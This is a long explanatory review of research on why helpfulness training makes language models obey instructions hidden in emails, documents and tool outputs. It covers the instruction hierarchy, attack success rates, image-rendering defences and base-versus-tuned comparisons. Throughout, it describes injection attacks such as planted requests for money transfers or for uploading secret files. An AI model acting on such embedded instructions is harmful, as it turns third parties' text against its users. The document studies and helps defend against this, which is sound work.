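# Why training language models to be helpful makes them follow instructions hidden in data

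## Embedded requests and how models learn to follow instructions

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one fragment at a time. Developers build assistants and agents on these models, and people give them text to read, such as emails, web pages, contracts and search results. Much of this text contains instructions, and models often follow them even though neither the user nor the application's developer asked them to.

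*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simulated email client that runs on Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model. The client's instructions allow it to summarise emails and to send emails when the user asks. They forbid it to answer any request, question or command in an email. The user asks for a summary of some emails, including one from Daniel, who is planning a team-building event and asks the reader to suggest an activity they enjoy. Daniel also asks for a reply with the subject "Confirm" to show that the message arrived. The model calls the email function and sends Daniel the confirmation.

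Daniel meant no harm, and the request was plainly for the owner of the inbox. It is an example of an *embedded request*, which is a malicious or innocent instruction inside material a model has received to process. An embedded request planted to divert the model is a *prompt injection*. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides injections by route. In a direct injection, the end user of an application types the text, for instance to make a translation service do something other than translate. An indirect injection arrives through third-party content. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists the usual carriers as web pages, issue reports, emails, documents, log entries and database records.

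Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", has complained that people often confuse it with *jailbreaking*. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past its safety training, for example to obtain help with a phishing email, and it often contradicts no earlier instruction. The two sometimes overlap. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged source, such as the developer. But a remedy for jailbreaks may do little against injections. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and an injected request can be harmless in itself, such as a request to confirm receipt of an email. As Zverev and colleagues argue, the problem is the source of the instruction, which a filter for harmful content does not check.

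A model also should not ignore every instruction it finds in data. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, an agent looking up a basketball result reaches a page that says "Click here" next to the score, and the user would want it to click.

### One sequence of tokens

A model receives the developer's rules, the user's question, its own earlier replies and any tool results as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Special tokens mark where each piece begins and ends and identify its *role*, meaning its source. The usual roles are system (the developer's instructions), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (text returned by a search, a file, an inbox or another source). OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss models has five roles because it separates the developer's instructions from a system message that contains technical settings. OpenAI warns that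 the models will not work correctly without this format.

Ye and colleagues describe what each tag is supposed to mean. A user tag marks text from outside that may be hostile and needs a response. An assistant tag marks the model's own output, which it can trust and continue. Models that reason at length before answering also have a tag for that reasoning, which marks conclusions to act on. A tool tag marks outside content that the model should use but never obey.

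These meanings are conventions that nothing in the model's architecture enforces. Zverev and colleagues contrast this with older safeguards in computing. Processors can mark a region of memory as non-executable, so that code an attacker writes there will not run, and database programmers developed techniques decades ago to stop user input from acting as a command. A language model has no comparable mechanism. The tool tag is one more token in the sequence, and it affects the output only as far as training has taught the model to respond to it. The model's behavior therefore depends on what training rewards and whether the examples include instructions it should not follow.

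### What each stage of training rewards

The first stage is text prediction. The model receives a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters to make each next token more probable. With $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ for everything before it and $p_\theta$ for the model's probabilities, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count toward the training loss and 0 for the rest. In text prediction, nearly all tokens count. Training this way produces a *base model*.

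During pretraining, an instruction is text like any other. Training rewards the model for predicting whatever comes next on a web page, whether that is the solution after an exercise or a complaint after a command. Nobody is giving the model a task, so it has no instructions to follow or ignore. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

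Pretraining has since become less distinct from the stage that follows it. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes pretraining on 20 trillion tokens of text. Web crawls make up nearly half of the mixture in the main phase, and the mixture also includes synthetic data in the style of the next stage. A recent base model may therefore have trained on many instructions paired with answers before anyone trains it as an assistant, which complicates experiments that compare base models with finished ones.

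*Instruction tuning* comes next. The loss is the same, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good responses. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI instruction-tuned GPT-3 as the first step towards InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and collected some 13,000 training prompts, partly from the contractors and partly from customers.

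Few prompts in the project included a text to work on. The contractors sorted the customers' prompts by use, and 45.6% asked the model to generate something, 12.4% asked an open question and 11.2% wanted ideas. Only 18.8% asked it to rewrite, summarise, classify, extract or answer from a given passage. The contractors could mark a response that failed to follow "the correct instruction", which might have caught a model that obeyed a stray instruction in a document, if any documents contained one. Nothing in the categories suggests that anyone collected such documents. The paper dates from March 2022, before the term "prompt injection" came into use.

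Instruction tuning now uses larger and more varied datasets. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents, stage by stage, how a team at Amazon turned an open base model into an agent. The team's instruction-tuning set has about 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, and the largest category by count, at 39.6%, is general tool use. The loss is computed only on the assistant's tokens, which make up 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion total, and excludes system messages, user turns and tool outputs. The model still receives the tool outputs as context, and it learns how to treat them from what the assistant does next in each example. If a tool output contained a stray instruction and the assistant ignored it, the example would slightly train the model to ignore such instructions. The paper describes no data collected for that purpose, though public datasets of this size may contain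 some by accident.

*Preference training* replaces the single good response with a judgement between responses. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and had them rank the set, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each response a score $r$. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, it minimised the average over pairs of

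$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so that a larger gap in favour of the preferred response means a smaller loss. The language model then answered fresh prompts, received the score as its reward, and paid a penalty for drifting too far from its instruction-tuned version. Each episode consisted of one prompt and one response.

The model learned to produce the responses that contractors preferred, so the team had to choose which qualities contractors should prioritise. During training, it asked them to put helpfulness to the user first. Only in the final evaluations did it ask them to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Training changed the model's behaviour so much that contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.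 The prompts were of the same kinds as before, so they gave the model no new kinds of examples of instructions to ignore.

Developers now arrange this stage in different ways. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pipeline of instruction tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Chang and colleagues left preference training until last because a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in a learned reward. They also excluded agent tasks from preference training because their reward model could not score such prompts reliably.

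The remaining stage is reinforcement learning on tasks, many of which take dozens of steps. The model makes several attempts at each task, a checker scores them, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable. In the general tool-use stage of *Rufus-Air*, the agent works in a synthetic environment with a database and about 35 tools. One task is to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. When the agent stops, a program gives a reward of 1 if the state of the database meets the success criteria and 0 otherwise. In the coding stage, the reward is 1 if the final state of the project passes the tests. In the search stage, another language model compares the final answer with a known one and can give partial credit, but the agent receives no positive reward unless it has made at least two successful tool calls. None of these rewards scores how the agent handles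 instructions it encounters during the task. Chang and colleagues don't mention planting any such instructions, though an agent that reads the open web will presumably encounter some.

One part of their pipeline does contain instructions that the model should resist. Before the agent stages, the model goes through a round of reinforcement learning on following instructions exactly, with a positive reward only if the response meets every requirement on a list. In some of the 13,000 conversations, the user later challenges the system message, and the model must keep to it. This trains the model on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instruction sources, but it covers conflicts between developer and user and doesn't involve tool outputs. The team also removed some cases where the model should decline, so that it would not learn to refuse too much.

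NVIDIA has gone further. It labelled part of the safety data for an earlier model by whether a prompt contained embedded adversarial instructions, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). For the successor, it trained more than ten specialist "teacher" models and used their token-by-token judgements to train the final model. One teacher specialises in indirect injection, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes its training tasks. The user makes an ordinary request that requires reading a record, such as a support ticket or a case summary, and the record contains a planted instruction to use a different and more sensitive tool. A program then checks whether the agent called that tool with the attacker's arguments. The training data therefore deliberately includes instructions that the model should ignore, although they belong to one specialism among many.

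### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted injections that make the model follow the injected instruction. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports this rate for Nemotron 3 Ultra without any added defence. The model followed 17 of 35 indirect injections (48.6%) in a set of finance tasks. The rate was 54.3% for tasks with files and 42.9% for telecommunications tasks. These rates are high for a model that had a teacher for resisting injections, but they don't measure how it would have done without that teacher, and the test attacks may have been quite unlike the training ones.

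An injection success rate depends on the attacks as well as the model, and changing only the attacks can change it substantially. Ye and colleagues gave agents a web page to summarise and counted an attack as successful if the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. Standard injections worked 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one, which reached 26%. A different style of injection raised the rate to between 56 and 70% on the same models. Studies also define success differently. *Render Before Reading* (2026), for example, counts any call to the function named in the injection as a success.

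A model that did nothing would score a perfect zero, so careful studies also report how many ordinary tasks a model completes. Nemotron 3 Ultra completed 96.7% of the ordinary finance tasks. The measure also covers only attacks, so it leaves out cases like Daniel's email, where there is no attacker. For those cases, Zverev and colleagues devised a separation score, which compares a model's responses to the same request when it appears as an instruction and when it appears as data.

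### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models act on embedded requests, and the reasons do not exclude one another.

1. Instruction tuning teaches obedience to text: after a great many examples in which a response carries out an instruction, the model carries out instructions wherever they occur.
2. Training does not teach models whose instructions count, so a stranger's sentence on a web page can weigh as much as the developer's or the user's.
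3. Models misjudge who is speaking, and treat text from a tool as the user's words, or even as their own reasoning, because it sounds that way.
4. Rewards for finishing tasks favour compliance, because an agent that acts on the instructions it finds along the way tends to complete more of them.

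## The view that instruction tuning teaches models to obey text

The first explanation traces the problem to the same training that makes a model useful. The argument has three steps:

1. Post-training, meaning everything that turns a base model into an assistant or agent, rewards the model for acting on imperative text.
2. Post-training rarely includes imperative text that the model should leave alone.
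3. The model therefore learns to act on imperative text wherever it appears.

Few people would dispute the first step. The second step fits most of the training sets described above. InstructGPT's prompts rarely included a document, and the Amazon team doesn't mention putting stray instructions in tool outputs. NVIDIA's training against injections is a recent exception.

The third step needs more support. Suppose every instruction in a training set comes from someone the model should obey. The rules "carry out instructions" and "carry out the user's instructions" then produce the same good responses and the same training loss. The first two steps don't establish which rule the model learns, because that depends on how it generalises.

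As early as 2023, Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues conjectured in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* that fine-tuning makes models so good at recognising instructions that they follow them even inside data. In their example, a model in an application that translates the user's text into Persian may carry out the text instead of translating it if it looks like an instruction. They did not test this experimentally, and they named a second cause, the lack of a clear boundary between instructions and data in the prompt.

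Two months later, *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) gave the same two causes but made a stronger claim about training, that language models can follow instructions only after instruction tuning. If so, a base model should be immune to embedded requests. A weaker version of the view is that base models may have some tendency to comply, and instruction tuning amplifies it.

In *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave eight chat models a question and search results with a second, harmless question added at the end. In one case, the user asked who played Doc in *Back to the Future*, and the added question asked for the actor's occupation. The system message told the models to ignore any instructions in the search results, but the added questions still easily diverted several of them. They concluded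 that some models were "overly instruction-tuned to follow any instruction phrase in the prompt".

Their results also indicate that skill at following instructions doesn't determine how often a model follows the wrong ones. Claude 2 and Zephyr-7B-Beta scored almost the same on a general test of following instructions (91.4% and 90.6%), yet Claude 2 was one of the two most robust models and Zephyr was the least robust. All eight models had gone through instruction tuning, so the study couldn't show what they would have done without it.

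### Text against images

If training teaches models to obey text in particular, they should be less likely to obey the same words in a form that rarely contained instructions during training. *Render Before Reading* tests this with models that accept both text and images. Such models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from text, while the images in their training are mostly there to be described or asked about.

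The team wrote 21 pairs of instructions that no single response could satisfy both of. The pairs asked for different one-word replies (such as "hello" and "goodbye"), a sentence about a cat or a dog, upper or lower case, or French or German. One instruction arrived as text and the other as a picture of text, with identical framing and no system message. The team varied which instruction was the picture and whether the picture or the text came first. It ran each pair five times in each of the four resulting arrangements, for a total of 420 queries to each of six models. Another language model judged which instruction each response had followed.

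When the models received only one instruction, they followed it almost every time, whether it appeared as text or in an image, so they could read the images and act on them. When the two instructions conflicted, every model followed the text more often. The preference was weakest in Claude Haiku 4.5, which followed the text about twice as often as the image, and strongest in Kimi-K2.6, which followed it about 300 times as often.

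The argument predicts this clear preference. But both instructions came directly from the user, so neither was an embedded request. The experiment also can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of pretraining, where text dominates as well.

The team used this preference as a defence. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay as text, while software converts every document or tool output into an image before the model reads it. Against a fixed set of attacks hidden in documents, this cut the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 mini from 75.0% to zero. The protection isn't limited to images, since converting the documents to speech also lowered the rate on two models that accept audio, from 27.3% to 1.3% on one and from 50.5% to 15.8% on the other.

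The defence is far from complete. The team also pooled attacks from two automated search methods and from human testers, many of them adjusted to the model or the defence. At least one of these attacks worked on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 97.8% of test cases with images, compared with 100% with text. The defence also made two of three models worse at software problems, where one misread character can spoil an edit. Those two models solved 9 or 10 percentage points fewer problems.

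Drawing the same text inside an image of a mock search results page lowered the attack success rate by a further 6 to 8 points on three models. Both versions were images, so the channel can't explain the difference. The team suggests that a familiar frame may lead models to treat the words as content to interpret, though it didn't isolate that cause.

### Teaching models to follow instructions in images

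The same team then trained models to follow instructions shown in images. It started with 14,973 prompts from a public dataset designed to teach models to follow precise instructions. Each prompt came with a program that checks whether a response meets the stated requirements. Qwen3.5-27B wrote the answers, and the team kept the 12,379 that passed every check. It rendered each prompt as an image and fine-tuned three open models, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen-3.5-4B and Qwen3-Omni-30B, to respond to the image with the correct text answer. The data contained no attacks, only instructions that the model should follow.

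The team tested the three models on 392 trials before and after fine-tuning. In each trial, the user asked in text for a short summary of a document and answers to three questions about it. The document was an image containing, in the middle, an instruction to make an unrelated tool call, such as booking a flight or transferring money. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate rose by 13 to 19 percentage points on all three models, or roughly 50 to 75 more successful attacks per model.

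This is the strongest causal evidence for the view, because the team intervened on the training itself. It compared each model with its earlier version, so differences in size, family or previous training can't explain the rise. The training examples asked for text answers, so they didn't teach the models to make tool calls. The team also froze each model's image encoder, which makes better vision an unlikely explanation, although the remaining layers could still have become better at reading rendered text.

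The training images also differed from the test images in that the whole image was the user's request. In the test, the user's request was in text, and the image was a document with a stranger's instruction hidden in it. The models carried a habit from training over to the test, as the third step of the argument predicts.

The team acknowledges that the experiment lacks a text-only control, in which a model would train on the same 12,379 examples as plain text and then face the same image attacks. If the attack success rate rose just as much, the cause would be more practice with instructions of any kind. That result would be consistent with the general view that instruction tuning teaches models to obey text, but not with the claim that this obedience is tied to the channel in which a model learned it. Almost any further training might also weaken resistance that developers had built in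 earlier. Fine-tuning on images without instructions, such as captioned photographs, would test that possibility.

The result also suggests that the rendering defence may not last. Developers train agents to operate computers by looking at the screen, and the team expects this training to narrow the gap between text and images.

### Base models and their tuned versions

*Render Before Reading* also compares the attack success rates of four open models before and after post-training, using the same kind of document attack.

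| Model | Text, base → tuned | Image, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% → 26.2% | 0.0% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% → 69.0% | 0.0% → 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% → 90.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% → 57.1% | 2.4% → 4.8% |

The text rate rose in every pair, and by more than the image rate did. For Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-1B, the text rate rose by a very large amount while the image rate barely moved. InternVL3.5-38B fits this pattern less well, because its base version already made the attacker's tool call in half of the text trials and post-training added only 7.1 points. Every percentage in the table is a whole multiple of 1/42, which suggests that each is based on 42 trials. If so, the 7.1-point increase is a difference of three trials.

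The base version of InternVL3.5-38B also followed text far more often than images (50.0% against 2.4%), so at least one model had a large gap between the channels before any instruction tuning. The team therefore says its results support the view that instruction tuning amplifies the gap, but don't show that it is necessary for the gap. It also calls the comparison correlational, because a released base model and its tuned version differ by a whole post-training pipeline. Such pipelines now often include a lot of practice with tools.

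That practice could distort the comparison. An attack counted as successful only if the model produced a call to the target tool that software could execute. Let $a$ be the share of trials in which a model attempts the injected action, and $c$ the share of those attempts that yield a working call. The measured rate is then

$$s = a \times c.$$

The explanation concerns $a$, but post-training can raise $s$ by raising $c$ alone. If the base version of Qwen3.5-9B managed a working call in 5% of its attempts (an invented figure), its measured rate of 2.4% would mean that it tried to obey in almost half of the trials. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) found a similar effect in a different setting, where the small model Qwen3-1.7B kept to its assigned task mainly because it could not carry out the competing instruction.

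A simple control would be to ask each base model, as the user, to call the same tools. If a model usually succeeded, a low attack success rate would mean that it could make the calls but ignored the embedded request. The paper describes no such control, so the large increases for Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-1B are hard to interpret. The result for InternVL3.5-38B is easier to interpret because its base version could clearly produce the calls, but post-training made the least difference to that model, which weakens the case for the view.

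### Two comparisons that point the other way

A side experiment in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training made a model comply with fewer injected instructions. Qwen3-4B-Base and the tuned Qwen3-4B received the same prompts in the same format. The base model complied with 65% of the injections and the tuned model with 28%.

Their test instead uses a system message that casts the model as a customer-service assistant for a company that sells widgets and gadgets, with instructions to decline anything unrelated to the company's products. The attack comes in the user's message, often as an open attempt to override those rules. A response counts as compliant if the model breaks its assigned role to follow the attack's instructions. The researchers labeled responses by keyword and validated the labels with a second language model. The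 model only has to write text, so a base model that can't produce a tool call is at no disadvantage.

But this test may make a base model look more obedient than it is, because to resist, the model has to follow the system message by politely declining and steering the conversation back to widgets. Base models have had little training in that. They continue the transcript, and in most of the text they learned from, an answer follows a request. The base model's 65% may therefore come as much from failing to follow the developer as from obeying the attacker. The document test doesn't have this problem, because even a model that writes nonsense counts as resisting.

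Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, also found no increase after tuning. They gave code-writing models 700 small, unfinished web programs, each with a comment describing an insecure way to finish it, and counted how often the completed code contained a security weakness. In the three model families where they tested both base and tuned versions, the rate fell after tuning, from 87.7% to 85.0% for DeepSeek-Coder, from 88.4% to 84.7% for Qwen2.5 and from 92.3% to 84.1% for Granite 4.0. They conclude that this behaviour is already present after pretraining and does not require instruction tuning.

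Their prompt, however, told the models to complete the parts of the code that the comments marked. A model that did so was carrying out the user's request, and finishing a partly written file is very close to what models learn to do in pretraining. The scoring adds some doubt, because the detectors checked for insecure code of any kind, not for obedience to the comment. In every program, input from a website visitor already flowed towards a sensitive operation, so a model could have written insecure code even if the comment had little influence on it.

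| | *Render Before Reading* | Wen and colleagues | Munir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the injected text appears | In a document the user supplies | In the user's own message | In a code comment the prompt says to complete |
| What counts as success | A working call to the target tool | Text that breaks the assigned role | Code with a detectable weakness |
| What resisting requires | Not making the call | Declining, as the system message asks | Writing safe code |
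| Base → tuned | 2.4–50.0% → 26.2–90.5% | 65% → 28% | 87.7–92.3% → 84.1–85.0% |

The scoring rules alone could explain the opposite results, because the tool-call rule lowers base models' rates and the role-keeping rule raises them. If so, the true effect of post-training might be small in both settings, or it might be in either direction.

Both results may also be real, with post-training affecting different kinds of embedded text differently. Developers train models on conflicts between a system message and a user, as the Amazon team did, but stray instructions in documents are much rarer in training. If models learn not to obey embedded text only in the situations that training covers, post-training should lower compliance with a user who openly attacks the system message and raise compliance with an instruction buried in a document. The figures fit this pattern, which is also consistent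 with the second step of the original argument, where missing examples are the cause. However, this explanation was formed after the results were known and relies on comparing different models on different tasks, so it is a hypothesis that needs testing.

The two tests also differ in whether the model can follow the injected instruction as well as its legitimate ones. In the document test, it can make the attacker's tool call and still write the summary, so the injection is an *additive request*, one that the model can satisfy alongside the user's task. In the customer-service test, it usually can't do both, because the system message forbids what the attacker wants. Post-training could make a model more willing to carry out extra requests and also stricter about following the rules it has been given.

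Wen and colleagues already have material that could help settle the matter. They wrote 600 further injections, put them in simulated search results from a company's knowledge base within the user's turn, and measured compliance without any tool call. The tuned Qwen3-4B complied with 25.0% of them. The paper gives no figure for the base model, which would show whether post-training raises compliance with text in a document when ability is not an obstacle.

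It would still be only one figure, and compliance depends heavily on how the injections are worded. In a pilot with 60 injections framed as support tickets, the same tuned model complied 73% of the time, compared with 25% on the larger set. That 48-point difference is larger than the 37-point gap between the base and tuned models in the customer-service test.

This evidence makes the claim that base models can't follow instructions hard to defend. A base model made the attacker's tool call in half of the trials in one study, and another base model broke its assigned role in 65% of cases. Recent base models are an imperfect test, though, because their pretraining data may include many instructions paired with answers. The claim may have been more accurate for the older models that Piet and colleagues used.

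### Models that learn only one task

Piet and colleagues built models without general instruction tuning for seven tasks, including summarising product reviews, translating English into French and detecting toxic comments. For each task, they collected up to 400 ordinary inputs and had GPT-3.5-Turbo produce the outputs. They then fine-tuned davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, on these pairs. The resulting models never receive a prompt. The one for product reviews, for example, takes in a set of reviews and returns a summary because it has learned to do nothing else. Output quality was within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

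Each attack was an instruction to abandon the task and print a single word. The researchers used 13 injections for each task and placed each one at the start, the end and a random point in the middle of the input. The most effective injections succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the single-task models. Across 23,400 attacked inputs, only two attacks succeeded against the single-task models.

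A response counted as a failure if it contained anything besides the word. To check how many partial successes this strict rule excluded, the researchers read the outputs for one task and found four among 3,900 attempts, so the undercount was small, at least for that task.

The fall from 87% to almost nothing supports the view less strongly than it appears to, because a single-task model differs from GPT-3.5-Turbo in more than its lack of general instruction tuning. Its input contains no legitimate instruction, so it never has to distinguish one instruction from another. It has also been trained to produce the same kind of output for every input, which might suppress a tendency to obey, whatever the source of that tendency. One could separate these effects by giving an instruction-tuned model the same narrow training. Piet and colleagues expected such a model to remain vulnerable because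 it could already interpret many tasks, but they didn't test one.

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, came close to that experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and three smaller base models on 1,500 examples to summarise reviews of beauty products. They then tried 72 injections to make each model add a word to the end of its summary, and 72 to make it reveal the current date. All of them worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The average success rate was 9.7% for the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, 11.1% for LLaMA 2-7B and 25.0% for Qwen1.5-4B.

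So narrow training did not protect a model that had already learned to follow instructions in general, while models without that background resisted most attacks. This fits the view's prediction and suggests that narrow training was only part of the reason for Jatmo's success. The comparison is rough, because the study is small and GPT-3.5-Turbo is far larger than the other models and comes from a different family. Among the three smaller models, the one that wrote the best summaries was also the easiest to divert, so some of the resistance may again have come from being unable to follow the injected instructions.

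The success rates of 10 to 25% also show that the method protects less well than the original tests suggested. Getting a model to add a word to a summary may be easier than getting it to abandon the summary, and the new attacks were more varied. Suri and McCrae also noticed that models without instruction tuning sometimes obeyed imperative words such as "append" and "rewrite". They attribute this to pretraining on tutorials, how-to pages and programming forums, where a command is often followed by compliance, but they did not test this explanation.

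If this view is right, skipping instruction tuning would reduce the problem but not remove it. It would also remove most of what people want from an assistant. Each task would need its own separately trained model, which a company might accept for a review summariser that does the same job every day. Piet and colleagues say the method doesn't suit interactive chat, where each prompt is used only once.

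## The view that models are not taught whose instructions count

An email assistant that ignored every instruction would be useless, because it couldn't summarise an inbox when its owner asked. The second explanation therefore places the fault in models giving a sentence in a stranger's email the same authority as one from the developer or the user, rather than in their readiness to follow instructions. Wallace and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of *instruction privileges*, because models often give text from untrusted third parties the same priority as the developer's system message.

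A difference in what the two models had learned about sources could explain why stray questions diverted Zephyr far more often than Claude 2. The first view struggles to explain this because the two models were equally skilled at following instructions. This view also suggests a different remedy, which is to teach the model to rank the sources of instructions without making it less obedient.

### Comparisons with older computers

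Wallace and colleagues compare a language model to an operating system. The kernel, the core of an operating system, has access to all memory and devices, while ordinary programs have fewer rights and must go through the kernel for further access. In a language model, they write, every instruction runs "as if it was in kernel mode". Text on a web page can then in effect act as a command with access to the user's private data and tools.

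The database and processor safeguards that Zverev and colleagues cite make a similar distinction. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program pastes it into its own command. The usual fix is to send the database a command with a blank in it and send the form's contents separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so the contents can't change its meaning.

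Neither this repair nor non-executable memory requires the program it protects to tell instructions from data. A language model has to make that distinction itself. According to *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), the problem starts when a conventional model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, because a given token gets the same embedding wherever it occurs. A word in the user's request and the same word in a document start out identical, and the model has to infer from context which one to act on.

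A new architecture could change the embeddings, but models would still differ from databases in a second way. A database can store the contents of a form without interpreting them, whereas a model has to interpret a document to do anything useful with it. For example, to summarize Daniel's email well, the model has to work out that he is asking for a confirmation and mention this, without acting on the request.

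Authority is also less fixed in language than in an operating system, where it depends on the instruction's source. Wallace and colleagues want models to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is *aligned* with the higher-ranked ones. If a developer sets up a car salesman bot, the bot should obey a user who asks it to speak Spanish, but not one who tells it to become a gardening helper. It also shouldn't explain the Navier–Stokes equation, because they count unrelated requests as misaligned. A model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be safe from injections, but they expect it would be much worse at following instructions.

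In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) note that a model should obey a tool output when, for example, a user asks a coding agent to complete the to-do items in a file. They suggest distinguishing "executable" from "non-executable" tool results, but the right label for a file depends on what the user asked for, so nobody can assign it permanently in advance.

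One way to rescue the comparison is to narrow the problem. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection on the assumption that someone tells the agent which inputs to trust. It excludes cases where the agent must work this out for itself, and cases where it should follow instructions in data because they fit the user's request. In most real situations, they say, the labels are clear: a random email is untrusted, and an email from someone you know is trusted. But Daniel is organising a team event, so the owner of the inbox presumably knows him, and his email would count as trusted. The assistant still shouldn't have sent the confirmation, because believing what a colleague writes doesn't mean letting him give orders to your software.

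### The separation score

To define the separation score, Zverev and colleagues treat a model $g$ as a function with two inputs, an instruction argument and a data argument, which returns a probability distribution over possible responses. Each test uses a task $s$, some data $d$ and a *probe* $x$, which is a short unrelated request. The score is

$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\, D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big),$$

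where $p$ is the distribution from which the tests come, $+$ joins two pieces of text, and $D$ measures how different two distributions are. The first distribution comes from placing the probe among the data, and the second from placing it among the instructions. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would respond identically in both cases and score zero. A model that never treated data as instructions would usually respond very differently, and score high.

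Nobody can calculate this directly for a real model because the distribution $p$ is unknown, the number of possible responses is enormous, and many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. The formula also measures only the difference between the responses, so even a model that obeyed probes only when they were in the data could score high.

The measurable version avoids these problems by using a *witness*, a word that should almost always appear in the response if the model carries out the probe and almost never if the model only processes it. In one test, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch that met with indifference. The probe, placed in the data, asks what a group of crows is called. The witness is "murder", which a sentiment analysis of that text has no reason to contain. GPT-4, Llama-3 and Phi-3 called the text negative and then added that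 a group of crows is a murder. Gemma-2B and Zephyr gave only the sentiment.

For test $i$ with witness $w_i$, let $y_i^I$ be the response with the probe in the instructions and $y_i^D$ the response with the probe in the data. The empirical separation score is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{sep}}(g) = \frac{\#\{i : w_i \in y_i^I \text{ and } w_i \notin y_i^D\}}{\#\{i : w_i \in y_i^I\}},$$

where $\#$ counts the tests that meet the condition. A separate *utility* score is the share of all tests in which the witness appears in $y_i^I$. It shows how often the model can answer the probe when it is supposed to.

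Suppose that a model takes five tests, with these invented results:

| Test | Witness appears with probe in instructions | Witness appears with probe in data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes |

The witness appears in four of the five responses in the middle column, so utility is 4/5, or 80%. Of those four tests, only test 2 separates the two positions, so the separation score is 1/4, or 25%. Suppose a weaker model doesn't know the answers to the probes in tests 3 and 5, so those witnesses never appear. Its utility falls to 2/5, or 40%, but its separation score doubles to 1/2, or 50%. The weaker model is no better at telling instructions from data, so the two scores have to be read together.

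### Results from 2024

The test set, called SEP (for "Should it be Executed or Processed?"), has 9,160 such tests. Zverev and colleagues wrote 30 kinds of task and 100 pairs of probes and witnesses by hand, and used GPT-4 to generate the more specific tasks and the data. They put the task in the system message and the data in the user's message, and tested nine models. For each model, they then tried several prompts that specified which text to obey, and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of tests. The prompt chosen for GPT-4 put the task and the data in separate labelled blocks, with a direction to follow only instructions in the task block.

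| Model | Separation, no added prompt | Separation, best prompt | Utility, no added prompt → best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | 83.3% → 96.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | 79.2% → 83.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 36.7% → 15.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.9% | 56.9% | 46.7% → 46.7% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 86.0% → 74.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 84.8% → 86.2% |

Without an added prompt, the nine models' separation scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%. Gemma-2B scored highest but had the lowest utility, so it may resemble the weaker model in the invented example. Fine-tuning raised separation further in the open models but lowered their utility.

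These unprompted scores make the models look worse than they are. As Zverev and colleagues point out, the system and user messages only stand in for instructions and data, and developers train chat models to respond to users. If a user's message ends by asking what a group of crows is called, an ordinary assistant should answer. GPT-4's score of 20.8% may therefore be low largely because the model responded to user messages as a chat model should.

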